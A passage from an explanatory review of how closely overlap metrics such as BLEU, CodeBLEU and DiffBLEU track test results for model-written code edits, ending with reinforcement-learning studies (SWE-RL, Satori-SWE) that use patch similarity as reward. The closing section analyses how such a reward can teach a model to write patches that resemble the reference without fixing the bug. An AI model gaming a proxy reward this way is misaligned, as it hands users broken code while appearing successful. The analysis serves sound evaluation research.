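The model's predictions for single tests were right 84.8% of the time, but about 85% of the tests passed, so always predicting a pass would have been just as accurate. The model identified only 8.3% of the failing tests, or 10.3% when Yadavally and colleagues counted low-confidence predictions about longer tests as failures. For whole patches, the predictions were right 71.4% of the time. The precision and recall in the same results imply that about 69% of the patches had the same outcome, so always predicting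 that outcome would have been nearly as accurate.

The predictions were more useful for comparing agents. Yadavally and colleagues ranked four agents' patches for each issue by the share of tests the model predicted they would pass. This ranking matched the true order exactly for 68% of the issues. Ranking the patches by similarity to the developer's fix was less reliable.

The best version of this method needs the text of the tests, so it can help when the project won't build but not when nobody has written tests. Yadavally and colleagues also tried replacing the tests with the developer's fix, which is what an overlap score compares against. This worked less well, and they suggest the reason is that a model and a developer may solve the same issue in different places. The models in the study date from 2024, and newer ones may predict test results much better. Anyone who relies on such predictions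 should first check them against real test runs. Khan and colleagues call for a similar check on language models that grade review comments, and found that most benchmarks using such graders don't report how well they agree with human experts.

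## How closely the scores follow test results, edit by edit

The examples so far show that overlap scores can misjudge an edit, but not how often this happens with real models. Gruzinov and colleagues collected a large set of edits, each with a score and a test result, to test Excision Score, their change-only score. This data set is also the most direct evidence available on BLEU, chrF and CodeBLEU.

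### Nine models on two benchmarks

They ran nine models on the tasks in HumanEvalFix and CanItEdit and collected three outputs per task from each. Five were commercial: Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano. The other four were small open models from the Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek Coder families, with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. They prompted each model to return the complete edited program, with no explanation or added comments.

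HumanEvalFix has 984 buggy snippets, which gave 984 × 9 × 3 = 26,568 candidates. The 105 programs in CanItEdit gave another 2,835. (CanItEdit has a short and a detailed instruction for each program, so this number implies that the experiment used only one of the two.)

Gruzinov and colleagues ran the tests on every candidate. On HumanEvalFix 45% of the candidates passed, and on CanItEdit 40% did. They then removed comments from all three texts, computed each score, and calculated its edit-level correlation with passing. On HumanEvalFix the correlations were:

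| Score | Uses the original | Correlation with passing | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excision Score, by token | yes | 0.643 | 0.636 to 0.651 |
| Excision Score, by line | yes | 0.599 | 0.592 to 0.607 |
| SARI | yes | 0.572 | 0.564 to 0.580 |
| BLEU | no | about 0.51 | 0.505 to 0.520 |
| Edit similarity | no | about 0.51 | 0.505 to 0.520 |
| CodeBLEU | no | about 0.50 | 0.494 to 0.510 |
| chrF | no | about 0.49 | 0.480 to 0.494 |

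(The last four correlations are the midpoints of their intervals.)

The four scores that don't use the original code are within 0.03 of each other. CodeBLEU's syntax trees and data-flow graphs gave it no advantage over BLEU or over edit similarity, which uses no knowledge of code. Excision Score by token is 0.13 above BLEU and 0.07 above SARI. Gruzinov and colleagues give the lead over SARI in relative terms, as 12%.

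Only 2% of the HumanEvalFix candidates matched the reference edit exactly, compared with 5% on CanItEdit. An exact match passes the tests, so roughly one in 20 passing HumanEvalFix edits was identical to the reference, although most of the bugs are tiny. Leaving out the exact matches lowered every correlation by 3% to 9% and didn't change the order of the scores on HumanEvalFix, so the correlations don't depend much on exact matches.

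### What a correlation of 0.51 means

The square of a correlation is the share of the variance in one quantity explained by a linear relation with the other. BLEU's correlation with test results is 0.51, and 0.51² = 0.26, so about three quarters of the variance in whether edits pass remains unexplained.

That correlation makes BLEU look a little worse than it is, because a test result has only two values and BLEU has many, so a straight line can't fit them perfectly. Suppose the scores followed a bell curve, and every candidate above some cutoff passed and every one below it failed. The score would then predict every result correctly, but at a pass rate of 45% its correlation with passing would be only about 0.80.

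It may be easier to think about pairs of edits. Assume, as in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.5, that the scores of passing and failing edits follow normal distributions of equal spread. The distance d between their averages, measured in units of that spread, is then

d = r ÷ √(p × (1 − p) × (1 − r²))

where r is the correlation and p the pass rate. With r = 0.51 and p = 0.45, d is about 1.19. A randomly chosen passing edit then outscores a randomly chosen failing one with probability Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This comes to about 80% for BLEU, compared with 50% for a score that carries no information. For Excision Score by token it is about 88%.

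These percentages are estimates, and real scores are unlikely to fit the assumption well because overlap scores cluster just below 1, especially when models return the original code unchanged.

The same assumption gives a rough estimate of how well BLEU would work for accepting or rejecting edits. The best cutoff would judge about 73% of the edits correctly, compared with 55% for rejecting every edit, and about three in ten accepted edits would fail their tests. With Excision Score by token, the best cutoff would judge about 80% correctly, and about two in ten accepted edits would fail. Either score could help a reviewer decide which untested edits to read first, but an error rate of 20% or more is far too high for merging code without reading it.

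### Why no score stood out on CanItEdit

On CanItEdit, the differences between the scores were not significant. BLEU and chrF followed the test results about as well as the scores that use the original code.

The size of the edits probably explains part of this. The reference edits change about 21% of the code in CanItEdit but only 5% in HumanEvalFix, so a change-only score removes less unchanged text in CanItEdit.

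Gruzinov and colleagues also point to the share of insertions. In HumanEvalFix the fixed code is about as long as the buggy code, but the reference edits in CanItEdit are on average 20% longer than the originals. Inserted tokens don't occur in the original, so a score gains little from a comparison with it. An overlap score already drops when those tokens are missing, which makes an untouched copy easier to spot when the task is to add code. If the original has 100 tokens and the reference edit adds a block of 20, an untouched copy has nearly perfect precision, but the brevity penalty lowers its BLEU score to about 0.82. The untouched `grade_shares`, which needs only one token replaced, scores 0.974.

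CanItEdit has about a ninth as many candidates as HumanEvalFix, so its confidence intervals are roughly three times as wide. That could hide a small difference between two scores, but probably not one of 0.13, Excision Score's lead over BLEU on HumanEvalFix. Excision Score's advantage therefore seems to be smaller on larger edits.

DiffBLEU, which runs BLEU on line-by-line diffs, followed test results well on CanItEdit but poorly on HumanEvalFix. A diff includes every changed line in full, and in HumanEvalFix most of a changed line is usually already correct.

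### Adding shared text on purpose

HumanEvalFix and CanItEdit differ in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of unchanged text. To do that, Gruzinov and colleagues varied only the amount of shared text. For each sample, they added the same 2,000 to 3,000 random characters (the letters a to f, spaces and line breaks) to the start of the original, the reference edit and the candidate. They kept the old test results because the added text doesn't affect whether an edit is right. The additions reduced the share of the text that the reference edit changes from 5% to 0.5% on HumanEvalFix and from 21% to 7% on CanItEdit.

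On HumanEvalFix, BLEU's correlation with passing fell from 0.51 to about 0.45, chrF's from 0.49 to 0.44 and CodeBLEU's from 0.50 to 0.46. Edit similarity's fell the most, from 0.51 to 0.40, while SARI's fell from 0.572 to 0.549. Excision Score and DiffBLEU were unaffected, as they were designed to be. On CanItEdit, the overlap scores' correlations also fell, but SARI's didn't.

By the estimate used above, a passing edit would now outscore a failing one on BLEU about 76% of the time instead of 80%, a small drop given how much irrelevant text there is.

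Moving every score towards 1 by the same factor would leave the correlations unchanged, so their fall needs another explanation. The prefixes vary in length, but the longest is only one and a half times the shortest. A more important reason is probably that the prefix hides differences in function length. Without a prefix, 20 wrong characters lower edit similarity by 0.10 in a function of 200 characters and by 0.02 in one of 1,000. With a prefix of 2,500 characters, they lower it by 0.007 and 0.006. The score then depends almost entirely on the number of changed characters, or raw edit distance, which is a poor guide to test results. Gruzinov and colleagues left raw edit distance out of their charts because its correlation was so low.

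The same would happen to a small function in a long file, so anyone who has to use BLEU or edit similarity on real code would do better to score the edited function than the whole file.

### How much of the gap unchanged text explains

Adding the prefix lowered the correlations with everything else held fixed, so unchanged text is one cause of the disagreement between overlap scores and tests. But it explains only part of the disagreement. If a score that perfectly predicted test results and had a bell-shaped distribution would reach a correlation of about 0.80, BLEU falls 0.29 short on HumanEvalFix. Excision Score by token, which removes nearly all the unchanged text, closes 0.13 of that gap.

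Even this 0.13 isn't all due to unchanged text, because Excision Score also has separate terms for additions and deletions. A better score that compares only the changes might recover somewhat more. The remainder fits the second view of the disagreement, that a program's text is a poor guide to what it does.

### Code written from scratch

Several groups compared overlap scores with test results for code that models wrote from a description before anyone did this for edits. Their results are useful as history, but they come from other tasks and mostly weaker models, and several use different correlation coefficients.

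Most of these studies report Spearman's or Kendall's correlation. Spearman's is the Pearson correlation of ranks instead of raw scores. Kendall's compares how many pairs of programs the score and the tests put in the same order with how many they put in opposite orders. Because many pairs tie on a pass-or-fail outcome, Spearman's coefficient can't exceed about 0.87 and Kendall's can't exceed about 0.71, even if every passing program outscores every failing one. Under the normal assumption, BLEU's 0.51 on HumanEvalFix corresponds to about 0.52 on Spearman's scale and 0.42 on Kendall's.

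Zhou, Alon and colleagues tested their CodeBERTScore in 2023 on programs that Codex had written for HumanEval problems in four languages. Tong and Zhang (2024), in *CODEJUDGE*, used HumanEval-X, a version of the same problems in five languages, and two harder Python sets. One was BigCodeBench, and the other was a sample of 100 competition problems from a benchmark called APPS. Their Spearman correlations with passing were:

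| Study and data | BLEU | chrF | CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou, Alon and colleagues, HumanEval | 0.30 to 0.36 | 0.32 to 0.38 | 0.20 to 0.33 |
| Tong and Zhang, HumanEval-X | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Tong and Zhang, BigCodeBench | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Tong and Zhang, APPS | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

On the competition problems, BLEU and chrF were almost useless for predicting whether code passed its tests. Such problems often have several solutions that share little text. A low pass rate may also have contributed, because correlations shrink when nearly all candidates fail. Tong and Zhang cite earlier work in which Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems but only 0.9% of APPS problems.

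In one of their examples, BLEU scores an incorrect program above a correct one. The task is to sort the letters of each word in a sentence alphabetically. A candidate that doesn't join the sorted letters back into words gets a BLEU score of 0.78, while a correct program that goes through the sentence letter by letter gets 0.23. CodeBLEU gives both 0.85.

Zhou, Alon and colleagues probably calculated Kendall's and Spearman's coefficients in different ways, so small differences in their results mean little. When the outcome is pass or fail and few scores are tied, Spearman's coefficient should be about 1.22 times Kendall's, as it is in Tong and Zhang's results. But for BLEU, Zhou, Alon and colleagues report a Kendall correlation of 0.48 and a Spearman correlation of 0.36 in Java, and 0.11 and 0.30 in C++.

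Results also vary within a single benchmark. Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation*, averaged three kinds of correlation. For BLEU, the average on HumanEval-X ranged from 0.32 in Java to 0.54 in Python. On competition problems from APPS, it was 0.07.

Naik's study is the closest comparison with HumanEvalFix. Naik tested ten models on HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python problems, and used the same coefficient as Gruzinov and colleagues. Pass rates averaged about 45%, as on HumanEvalFix. Edit similarity correlated with passing at 0.19, compared with 0.51 for the bug fixes in HumanEvalFix. By the normal estimate, a passing program would outscore a failing one about 61% of the time in Naik's study, compared with 80% on HumanEvalFix.

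Edit similarity followed test results much more closely on edits, where most of the text is unchanged, than on code written from scratch. This is probably because a small bug has few sensible fixes, while a function written from a description can take many correct forms, so distance from the reference is more informative for edits. The size of the difference is uncertain, though, because the two experiments used different models and problems, and two of Naik's ten models passed less than 3% of the time.

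### Program repairs and decompiled code

Few other studies have correlated overlap scores with correctness for individual edits. *FixEval* (2022), a benchmark of fixes to contest programs, has both overlap scores and tests, but it computes BLEU over the whole test set, so the result can't show whether BLEU distinguishes correct fixes from incorrect ones.

The nearest thing to a second test on edits is in the study by Zhou, Kim and colleagues. They used 189 patches from automatic repair tools, which experienced developers had judged for correctness. The Pearson correlation with those judgments was 0.29 for BLEU, 0.28 for chrF++ (chrF with short runs of whole words added) and 0.26 for CodeBLEU. (The paper isn't consistent about which of two columns is Pearson's and which is Spearman's, but they differ by less than 0.02 here.)

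These correlations are much lower than those on HumanEvalFix. But they are correlations with human judgment instead of test results, and the patches come from a 2019 dataset, so the tools that wrote them predate current language models. With 189 patches, each correlation is uncertain by about 0.13 in either direction.

Zhou, Kim and colleagues built an alternative to these scores called SWE-Judge, which has GPT-4o mini rate each patch in several ways and averages the ratings. It reached 0.61, or 0.775 after they used ten patches with known answers to choose the best of 57 combinations of ratings, though with so few examples that choice depends a lot on chance. A small language model that read the code therefore agreed with the developers far better than any overlap score did.

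The newest figures come from decompilation, which turns machine-level code back into a higher-level form. In *Beyond BLEU*, Näumann, Keidel and colleagues (2026) generated 1,024 random C programs that each print a checksum of their intermediate results. They compiled the programs without optimization and again with heavy optimization, then used Meta's LLM Compiler to decompile the results. They recompiled the decompiled code, compared the new assembly code with the old, and checked whether the checksums matched.

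With optimization off, the correlation with a matching checksum was −0.03 for BLEU and −0.05 for CodeBLEU. With heavy optimization, it was 0.18 for BLEU and 0.35 for CodeBLEU, and the average CodeBLEU score was 0.80 for correct translations and 0.75 for wrong ones.

Näumann and colleagues could score only translations that compiled. This probably lowers the correlations, since it removes the most broken outputs, which HumanEvalFix includes. Recompiling can also rearrange correct code. Their results are a reason not to assume that 0.5 is typical, but they aren't an estimate for edits.

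The Pearson correlations side by side:

| Data | Outcome | BLEU | CodeBLEU | Edit similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes, Gruzinov and colleagues | tests | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Repair patches, Zhou, Kim and colleagues | developers' judgment | 0.29 | 0.26 | |
| Code from scratch, Naik | tests | | | 0.19 |
| Decompiled code, optimization off, Näumann and colleagues | checksum | −0.03 | −0.05 | |
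| Decompiled code, heavy optimization, Näumann and colleagues | checksum | 0.18 | 0.35 | |

The problem seems to persist with newer models. *CONCUR* (2026) tests models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on writing concurrent programs, which run several tasks at once. Correct programs had a somewhat higher median CodeBLEU score (0.536) than incorrect ones, but the scores overlapped substantially, and some incorrect programs outscored correct ones.

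### How far the HumanEvalFix result carries over

The correlation of 0.51 comes from a pool of nine very different models, and pooling can create a correlation by itself. For example, a weak model might pass 20% of the time with an average score of 0.80, and a strong one 70% of the time with an average of 0.95. Within each model, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 and no relation to passing. If each model contributes the same number of candidates, the pooled correlation is still about 0.42, because a high score usually means that the strong model wrote the edit.

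Pooling tasks can lower the correlation. A score that ranks the edits to each function perfectly can still correlate weakly with test results when the functions are mixed, as in the earlier example with functions of 50 and 500 tokens. The published correlations don't separate these effects, so 0.51 may overstate or understate how well BLEU ranks several edits of one function by one model.

The confidence intervals are also too narrow to apply to other bugs. They are about as narrow as they would be if all 26,568 candidates were independent, but the candidates are 27 attempts at each of 984 snippets, and the snippets are versions of only 164 problems in six languages. The intervals describe these problems well, but a different set of bugs could easily give a correlation outside them.

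Each task also had only one reference edit, so a correct fix that differed from it would score lower. More references might raise the correlations, particularly for CanItEdit, where the instructions allow more varied solutions. Both benchmarks also consist of small programs. The prefix test suggests that overlap scores would do worse on long files, but it used random letters, which are a crude substitute for real code.

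The models date from 2023 to 2025. Current models pass more often, which lowers the correlation even if the score gap between passing and failing edits stays the same. At a pass rate of 90%, the gap that gives a correlation of 0.51 on HumanEvalFix would give about 0.34. Over-editing could lower the correlation further, because working fixes that change more code than necessary get low overlap scores.

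Gruzinov and colleagues were testing their own score, Excision Score. They chose the competing scores, decided how to split code into tokens and removed comments, and any of these choices could have favored Excision Score. This matters more for its lead over SARI than for the result on BLEU, chrF and CodeBLEU, whose correlations are so close together that no single choice is likely to explain them. They posted the paper in October 2025 and revised it that December, and nobody seems to have published a replication since. They released the models' outputs, the test results and their code, so others could check the correlations within each model or each task without running any model again.

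## Whether averages over many models are more reliable

For single edits on HumanEvalFix, BLEU's correlation with test results is only about 0.51. On the same benchmark, *NoFunEval* reports a correlation of 0.978 between DiffBLEU and test accuracy, and calls DiffBLEU "a reliable and light-weight alternative" to running the code. The main difference is that 0.978 is a model-level correlation, in which each data point is one model's average. DiffBLEU tracked test results poorly on HumanEvalFix when Gruzinov and colleagues treated each candidate as a data point, so the higher correlation doesn't simply mean that DiffBLEU is a much better score.

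### The NoFunEval comparison

The 27 models in the comparison date from 2024 or earlier. On the 164 Python functions in HumanEvalFix, their pass rates ranged from 7.7% for StarCoder-1B to 90.2% for GPT-4. Each pass rate is based on 3,280 candidates (20 attempts per function), but the correlation is based on only 27 points, one per model. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.95 to 0.99 for the correlation. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because many of the models are variants of one another.

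For 98 of its own tasks, about making Android apps faster or less demanding of memory, bandwidth or energy, *NoFunEval* uses DiffBLEU as the only measure. On two other groups of tasks, its authors could compare DiffBLEU with CodeQL, a tool that scans code for known faults without running it. They repeated the comparison with four styles of prompt:

| Tasks | Number of tasks | Correlation, by prompt | Average |
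|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability | 145 | 0.82 to 0.97 | 0.908 |
| Security | 41 | 0.66 to 0.75 | 0.719 |

They suggest that the security figure is lower because there are many valid ways to fix a vulnerability. The small number of tasks may also contribute. CodeQL's errors may too, since a model can clear a warning by deleting the offending code.

The bugs in HumanEvalFix are small and usually have few sensible fixes, which favors any metric that compares code with a reference. Reducing an app's memory use is more open-ended, so 0.978 is weak evidence that DiffBLEU works on those 98 tasks. It is not evidence that BLEU, chrF or CodeBLEU work, because they reward unchanged copies and DiffBLEU does not.

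### Why averaging raises the correlation

Suppose that passing edits score 0.86 on average and failing edits 0.80, whichever model wrote them, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each group. If half of all edits pass, the correlation between score and passing across individual edits is 0.51, and many failing edits score higher than passing ones.

A model's average score is then, apart from chance,

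average score = 0.80 + 0.06 × pass rate

Take five models with pass rates of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Their expected averages are 0.806, 0.818, 0.830, 0.842 and 0.854, which lie on a straight line. Chance moves each average a little off the line. With one attempt at each of 164 tasks, the standard deviation of that error is 0.05/√164, or about 0.004, because scores that are too high on some tasks cancel scores that are too low on others. The differences in pass rate spread the averages by about 0.017. So the model-level correlation is about

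0.017 ÷ √(0.017² + 0.004²) ≈ 0.97

This figure is nearly the same as the one in *NoFunEval*, even though it comes from a score that is no better on single edits than BLEU is on HumanEvalFix. It arose because averaging shrank the errors and the models differed greatly in ability.

Now suppose the five models have pass rates of 46%, 48%, 50%, 52% and 54%. The errors are as large as before, but differences in measured pass rate now spread the averages by only about 0.003, and much of that spread is due to chance. The correlation falls to about 0.6. If all five models were equally good, it would be 0.51 again, because grouping the edits by model would be the same as grouping them arbitrarily.

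### Models that are close in ability

The same calculation applies to the real models, whose pass rates on HumanEvalFix have a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.978, a model's DiffBLEU score typically differs from the fitted line by as much as the line rises over about 5 percentage points of pass rate. That difference hardly matters when comparing StarCoder-1B with GPT-4. But seven of the 27 models have pass rates between 72.3% and 81.7%. If their scores are typically as far from the line as the other models' scores, the correlation between DiffBLEU and pass rate among those seven would be only about 0.57.

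*CONCUR*, the benchmark of concurrent programs written from scratch, gives the pass rates and average scores of 23 models. Its version of CodeBLEU uses only the syntax-tree and data-flow parts, and a program passes if it compiles and a tool that explores the possible orderings of its threads finds no error. Correlations calculated from these published averages are:

| Models | Pass rates | Correlation with CodeBLEU |
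|---|---|---|
| All 23 | 2.6% to 77.4% | 0.72 |
| Without the best four | 2.6% to 49.6% | 0.45 |
| The ten ranked fifth to fourteenth | 28.7% to 49.6% | 0.31 |

CodeBLEU sometimes ranks two models in the wrong order even when their pass rates are far apart. Code edited by Zephyr 7B passes its tests 3.5% of the time and code edited by Llama 3.3 70B passes 49.6% of the time, but Zephyr has the higher CodeBLEU score (0.531 against 0.514).

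Researchers in machine translation and summarization found this problem earlier, when they compared metrics with human ratings instead of tests. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, found that one or two unusually good or bad systems can produce most of a high correlation. For English-to-Kazakh translation, BLEU's correlation with the ratings fell from 0.85 over 11 systems to 0.58 after they removed two outliers. The correlation was also erratic in small groups of similar systems. For German-to-English translation, BLEU scores agreed perfectly with the human ratings of the systems ranked second to fifth, but had a correlation of −1 with the ratings of the top four.

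Mathur and colleagues recommend dropping any system whose rating is more than 2.5 robust standard deviations from the median. None of the 27 models on HumanEvalFix is an outlier by that rule, so the correlation of 0.978 doesn't depend on one or two extreme models. It comes from models spread evenly over nearly the whole range of pass rates.

People mostly compare systems with similar scores, so *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) calculated the correlation using only such pairs. For pairs less than half a point apart on ROUGE, which made up a fifth of all pairs in one dataset, Kendall's correlation was about 0.08, meaning that ROUGE picked the better system about 54% of the time. For translation, Mathur and colleagues found that a BLEU lead of one or two points, typical of published improvements, matched a real improvement in human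 judgments only about half the time. Evtikhiev and Sokolov's five-point threshold for short Python answers is a reason for similar caution about code.

### Errors that averaging doesn't remove

The numerical example assumed that a passing edit has the same expected score whichever model wrote it. Real models have tendencies that shift their scores in the same direction on every task.

Suppose model A passes the tests on 60% of tasks and follows the pattern above, so its average score is 0.836. Model B passes on 80% but renames variables and adds checks, which lowers all its scores by 0.06, so its average is 0.788. Model B ranks lower even though it passes more often, and a benchmark of a million tasks would give the same result.

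Models that often return the input unchanged get higher overlap scores. *FixEval* tested two small models, PLBART and CodeT5, on repairing programs submitted to programming contests. In one version of the task, the input also included the contest site's verdict, such as "wrong answer" or "time limit exceeded".

| | BLEU, Java | Pass rate, Java | BLEU, Python | Pass rate, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
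| Unchanged copy | 80.3 | 0% | 68.6 | 0% |
| PLBART | 58.5 | 7.5% | 61.9 | 6.2% |
| PLBART with verdict | 59.8 | 8.4% | 62.3 | 7.0% |
| CodeT5 | 62.3 | 8.7% | 64.9 | 6.9% |
| CodeT5 with verdict | 62.5 | 10.9% | 64.7 | 7.3% |

BLEU puts the four Java results from trained models in the right order, with a correlation of 0.80. Adding the copy changes the correlation to −0.89. In Python, BLEU puts two of the six pairs of trained models in the wrong order, but the pass rates in those pairs differ by less than half a point and come from only two programs per problem, so the differences could be due to chance.

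No serious model copies its input every time, but some do it often. In the vulnerability-repair study, the ranking of the models reversed when the score compared only the changes. Giving partial credit for each test passed has a similar weakness. In *FixEval*, the unchanged Java programs passed 38% of their tests on average, compared with 45% for the best model's repairs.

Overlap can also misorder models that write code from scratch. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, scored each program against every human solution to its problem and kept the highest BLEU score. They compared a GPT-2 model of 0.1 billion parameters with GPT-Neo, which has 2.7 billion:

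| Problems | BLEU, GPT-2 | BLEU, GPT-Neo | Pass rate, GPT-2 | Pass rate, GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 26.8 | 27.1 | 1.00% | 3.90% |
| Interview | 29.7 | 29.1 | 0.33% | 0.57% |
| Competition | 30.2 | 29.3 | 0% | 0% |

The weaker model gets the higher BLEU score on the two harder groups of problems, and both models' BLEU scores rise as the problems get harder and the pass rates fall. An average BLEU score over easy problems therefore can't be compared with an average over hard ones. However, these results are weak evidence about ranking models, because the BLEU differences are under one point and both models failed almost all the problems.

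The 2026 evidence is more troubling, because here the models differ greatly in ability. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Code Translation Techniques*, ran 11 systems that translate functions between programming languages and measured both CodeBLEU and computational accuracy (the pass rate). On a benchmark with five languages, the best system was UniTrans, which has GPT-3.5 generate tests and repair its translations when they fail. It reached 94.4%. Two small models trained specifically on code, VIM-PT and StructCoder, reached 34.3% and 19.3%, but their CodeBLEU scores were close to UniTrans's. (StructCoder translates only between Java and C#, so its average covers fewer tasks.)

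A wide range of ability among models evidently doesn't guarantee a high model-level correlation. Fan and colleagues also found that passing translations had CodeBLEU scores 16 to 28 points higher than failing ones for the small trained models, but only about 10 to 13 points higher for the systems built on large language models. They infer that large models focus on what the program does instead of translating it line by line. The small models learned from pairs of matching programs, which probably taught them to write code that looks like a reference even when it doesn't work.

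The narrower gap also makes CodeBLEU poor at distinguishing large models from each other. With a gap of 10 points, raising the pass rate from 85% to 95% adds only one point to the average CodeBLEU score, which a slight difference in style could easily cancel.

Fan and colleagues tested CodeBLEU rather than DiffBLEU, and they tested it on translations, which share much less text with their input than edits do. Their result still shows what can go wrong when a comparison mixes different kinds of models.

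### Sorting models, choosing between rivals and accepting an edit

How far the 0.978 can be trusted depends on how far apart two models are. If other models scatter around the line as those 27 did, independently and in a bell curve, the chance that DiffBLEU ranks two of them correctly on HumanEvalFix is roughly:

| Difference in pass rate | Chance of the right order |
|---|---|
| 20 points | over 99% |
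| 10 points | 91% |
| 5 points | 75% |
| 2 points | 61% |

DiffBLEU is good enough to sort a mixed set of models into strong, middling and weak on small bug fixes, so someone could reasonably use it to drop the weak ones before running the full tests. The case for using BLEU or CodeBLEU this way is weaker, and anyone who does should first check how often each model returns its input unchanged.

More often, people need to choose between models with similar pass rates, and that requires running tests. The best models today probably all pass most of HumanEvalFix, so their pass rates differ by only a few points, and DiffBLEU is not much better than chance at picking the better of two models that close. The same is true of two versions of one model during development, unless the change is large.

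The model-level correlation of 0.978 is irrelevant to accepting or rejecting one edit, since there is nothing to average. The edit-level correlation of 0.51 applies, but it is too low for that purpose. Neither correlation measures how well a metric picks the best of several edits to the same function. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) defines one that would: the correlation among the outputs for each input, averaged over all inputs.

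## What happens when models are trained to raise text similarity

In the comparisons above, researchers scored edits that models had already written. Training a model to raise the score is a harder test of the metric. In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at each task, a formula assigns each a reward, and training makes the higher-reward attempts more likely. If the reward is similarity to a reference edit, the model may learn to fix bugs, because correct fixes often resemble the reference. But it may also learn to write patches that resemble the reference without fixing the bug. A correlation measured before training isn't enough to predict which will happen, because training changes the edits the model writes.

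BLEU over a whole function would be an especially risky reward, because a model would get nearly the full reward for returning `grade_shares` unchanged and very little for the correct rewrite. The main experiments with similarity rewards compare patches instead, so their rewards are closer to scores computed only on the changed code.

### SWE-RL

Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to fix reported issues in real software. The reward never runs any code:

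reward = −1 if the output has the wrong format

reward = similarity of the model's patch to the developer's patch otherwise, from 0 to 1

SequenceMatcher, a standard Python tool, computes the similarity. It finds the longest run of characters that the two patches share, then looks for further shared runs on either side. The score is twice the number of matched characters divided by the total length of both patches. An unchanged copy of the code has an empty patch, so its reward can't be positive.

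Skipping the tests allowed training on a very large pool of data. Wei and colleagues collected GitHub activity from 2015 to August 2024 and copied 4.6 million code repositories, leaving out those used in their evaluation. After filtering, they had about 11 million pull requests (changes that developers propose to a project). For training, they chose pull requests that were linked to a bug report and changed program files. In each of 1,600 training steps, the model made 16 attempts to fix each of 32 reported bugs, or about 819,000 attempts in all.

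The training method, GRPO, compares each attempt only with the other attempts at the same issue:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The advantage compares attempts at the same task, so it isn't affected by differences between long and short tasks, which lower edit-level correlations. The reward only has to rank several attempts at one task, but the published correlations don't measure how well it does that. Because the advantage is divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, tiny differences in reward can also have a large effect.

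Suppose a model makes three attempts at fixing `grade_shares`. Counting only the removed and added lines, without indentation, the rewards would be:

| Added line | What the function does | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| `elif score == pass_mark:` | fails students between the pass mark and the top mark | 0.98 | +0.9 |
| `elif score < pass_mark:` | swaps passes and fails | 0.97 | +0.4 |
| `elif not score < pass_mark:` | works correctly | 0.93 | −1.4 |

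This training step would make the model less likely to produce the only correct fix of the three. If a fourth attempt matched the reference edit exactly, it would get the highest reward, and the step would make that correct fix more likely. A similarity reward therefore works best when the model's correct fixes usually look like the developer's.

Pass rates rose after training. The trained model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked real issues where a patch counts only if it passes the tests. Running tests to choose a patch also helped. The system generated 500 patches per issue and selected one partly by running tests the model had written. With 20 patches per issue, it solved 33.6%.

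Wei and colleagues also measured repair alone, giving each model the files that needed changing and accepting one answer without any test runs:

| Model | Correct format | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| Original Llama, majority vote over 20 answers | 44.6% | 16.6% |
| Llama trained on worked examples | 96.2% | 29.6% |
| Llama trained with the similarity reward | 95.6% | 34.8% |

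Much of the rise from 5.4% to 34.8% comes from learning the format. The original model solved 44% of the issues for which it produced a valid edit, and the trained model solved 36%, though the original's valid edits may have been for easier issues. The model trained on worked examples is a fairer comparison because it had already learned the format. The model trained with the similarity reward solved 26 more issues than that model, a gain of 5.2 percentage points. But the two models' training data differed, so the reward may not account for all of the gain.

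Another experiment by Wei and colleagues more cleanly separates the effect of rewarding format from that of rewarding similarity. They trained a second model with a reward of 1 for an exact match with the developer's patch, 0 for any other valid patch and −1 for a wrong format. Exact matches were so rare that the average reward was still about zero at the end of training, so this was almost purely a format reward. The second model learned the format about as well as the first but fixed fewer issues, so rewarding partial similarity evidently taught the first model something about repair.

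The model also improved on tasks that have no developer's patch to imitate. Its pass rate on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, rose from 76.2% to 79.9%, while training on worked examples lowered it to 73.2%. This suggests that the model learned more than how to make patches look right. Wei and colleagues still list as a limitation that the reward does not account for equivalent code, which may keep a model from exploring other correct fixes.

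### A model that already writes valid patches

Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Satori-SWE*, found much less benefit from the same kind of reward. They started from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had already trained on developers' patches. They then compared the string-matching reward from *SWE-RL* with a reward model, a separate neural network trained to classify patches as correct or incorrect. The results on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified were:

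| Training | Issues solved | Patches with valid syntax |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 137 | 427 |
| String matching | 140.7 | 478 |
| Reward model | 171 | 404 |
| Both | 179.3 | |

Training with string matching led to 51 more patches with valid syntax but only about 4 more solved issues. The model mostly learned the form of a good patch without getting much better at repair. Training with the reward model led to 34 more solved issues but also more syntax errors. Combining the two worked best, so string matching was useful as a supplement.

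The different starting points may partly explain the contrast with *SWE-RL*. The original Llama rarely produced a valid edit, so it had far more to gain from learning the format. Zeng and colleagues also had only 29,404 training examples, and they rewarded each patch for improving on an earlier one. Any of these differences could have reduced the benefit of string matching.

### Lexical and semantic similarity in Nemotron-Cascade

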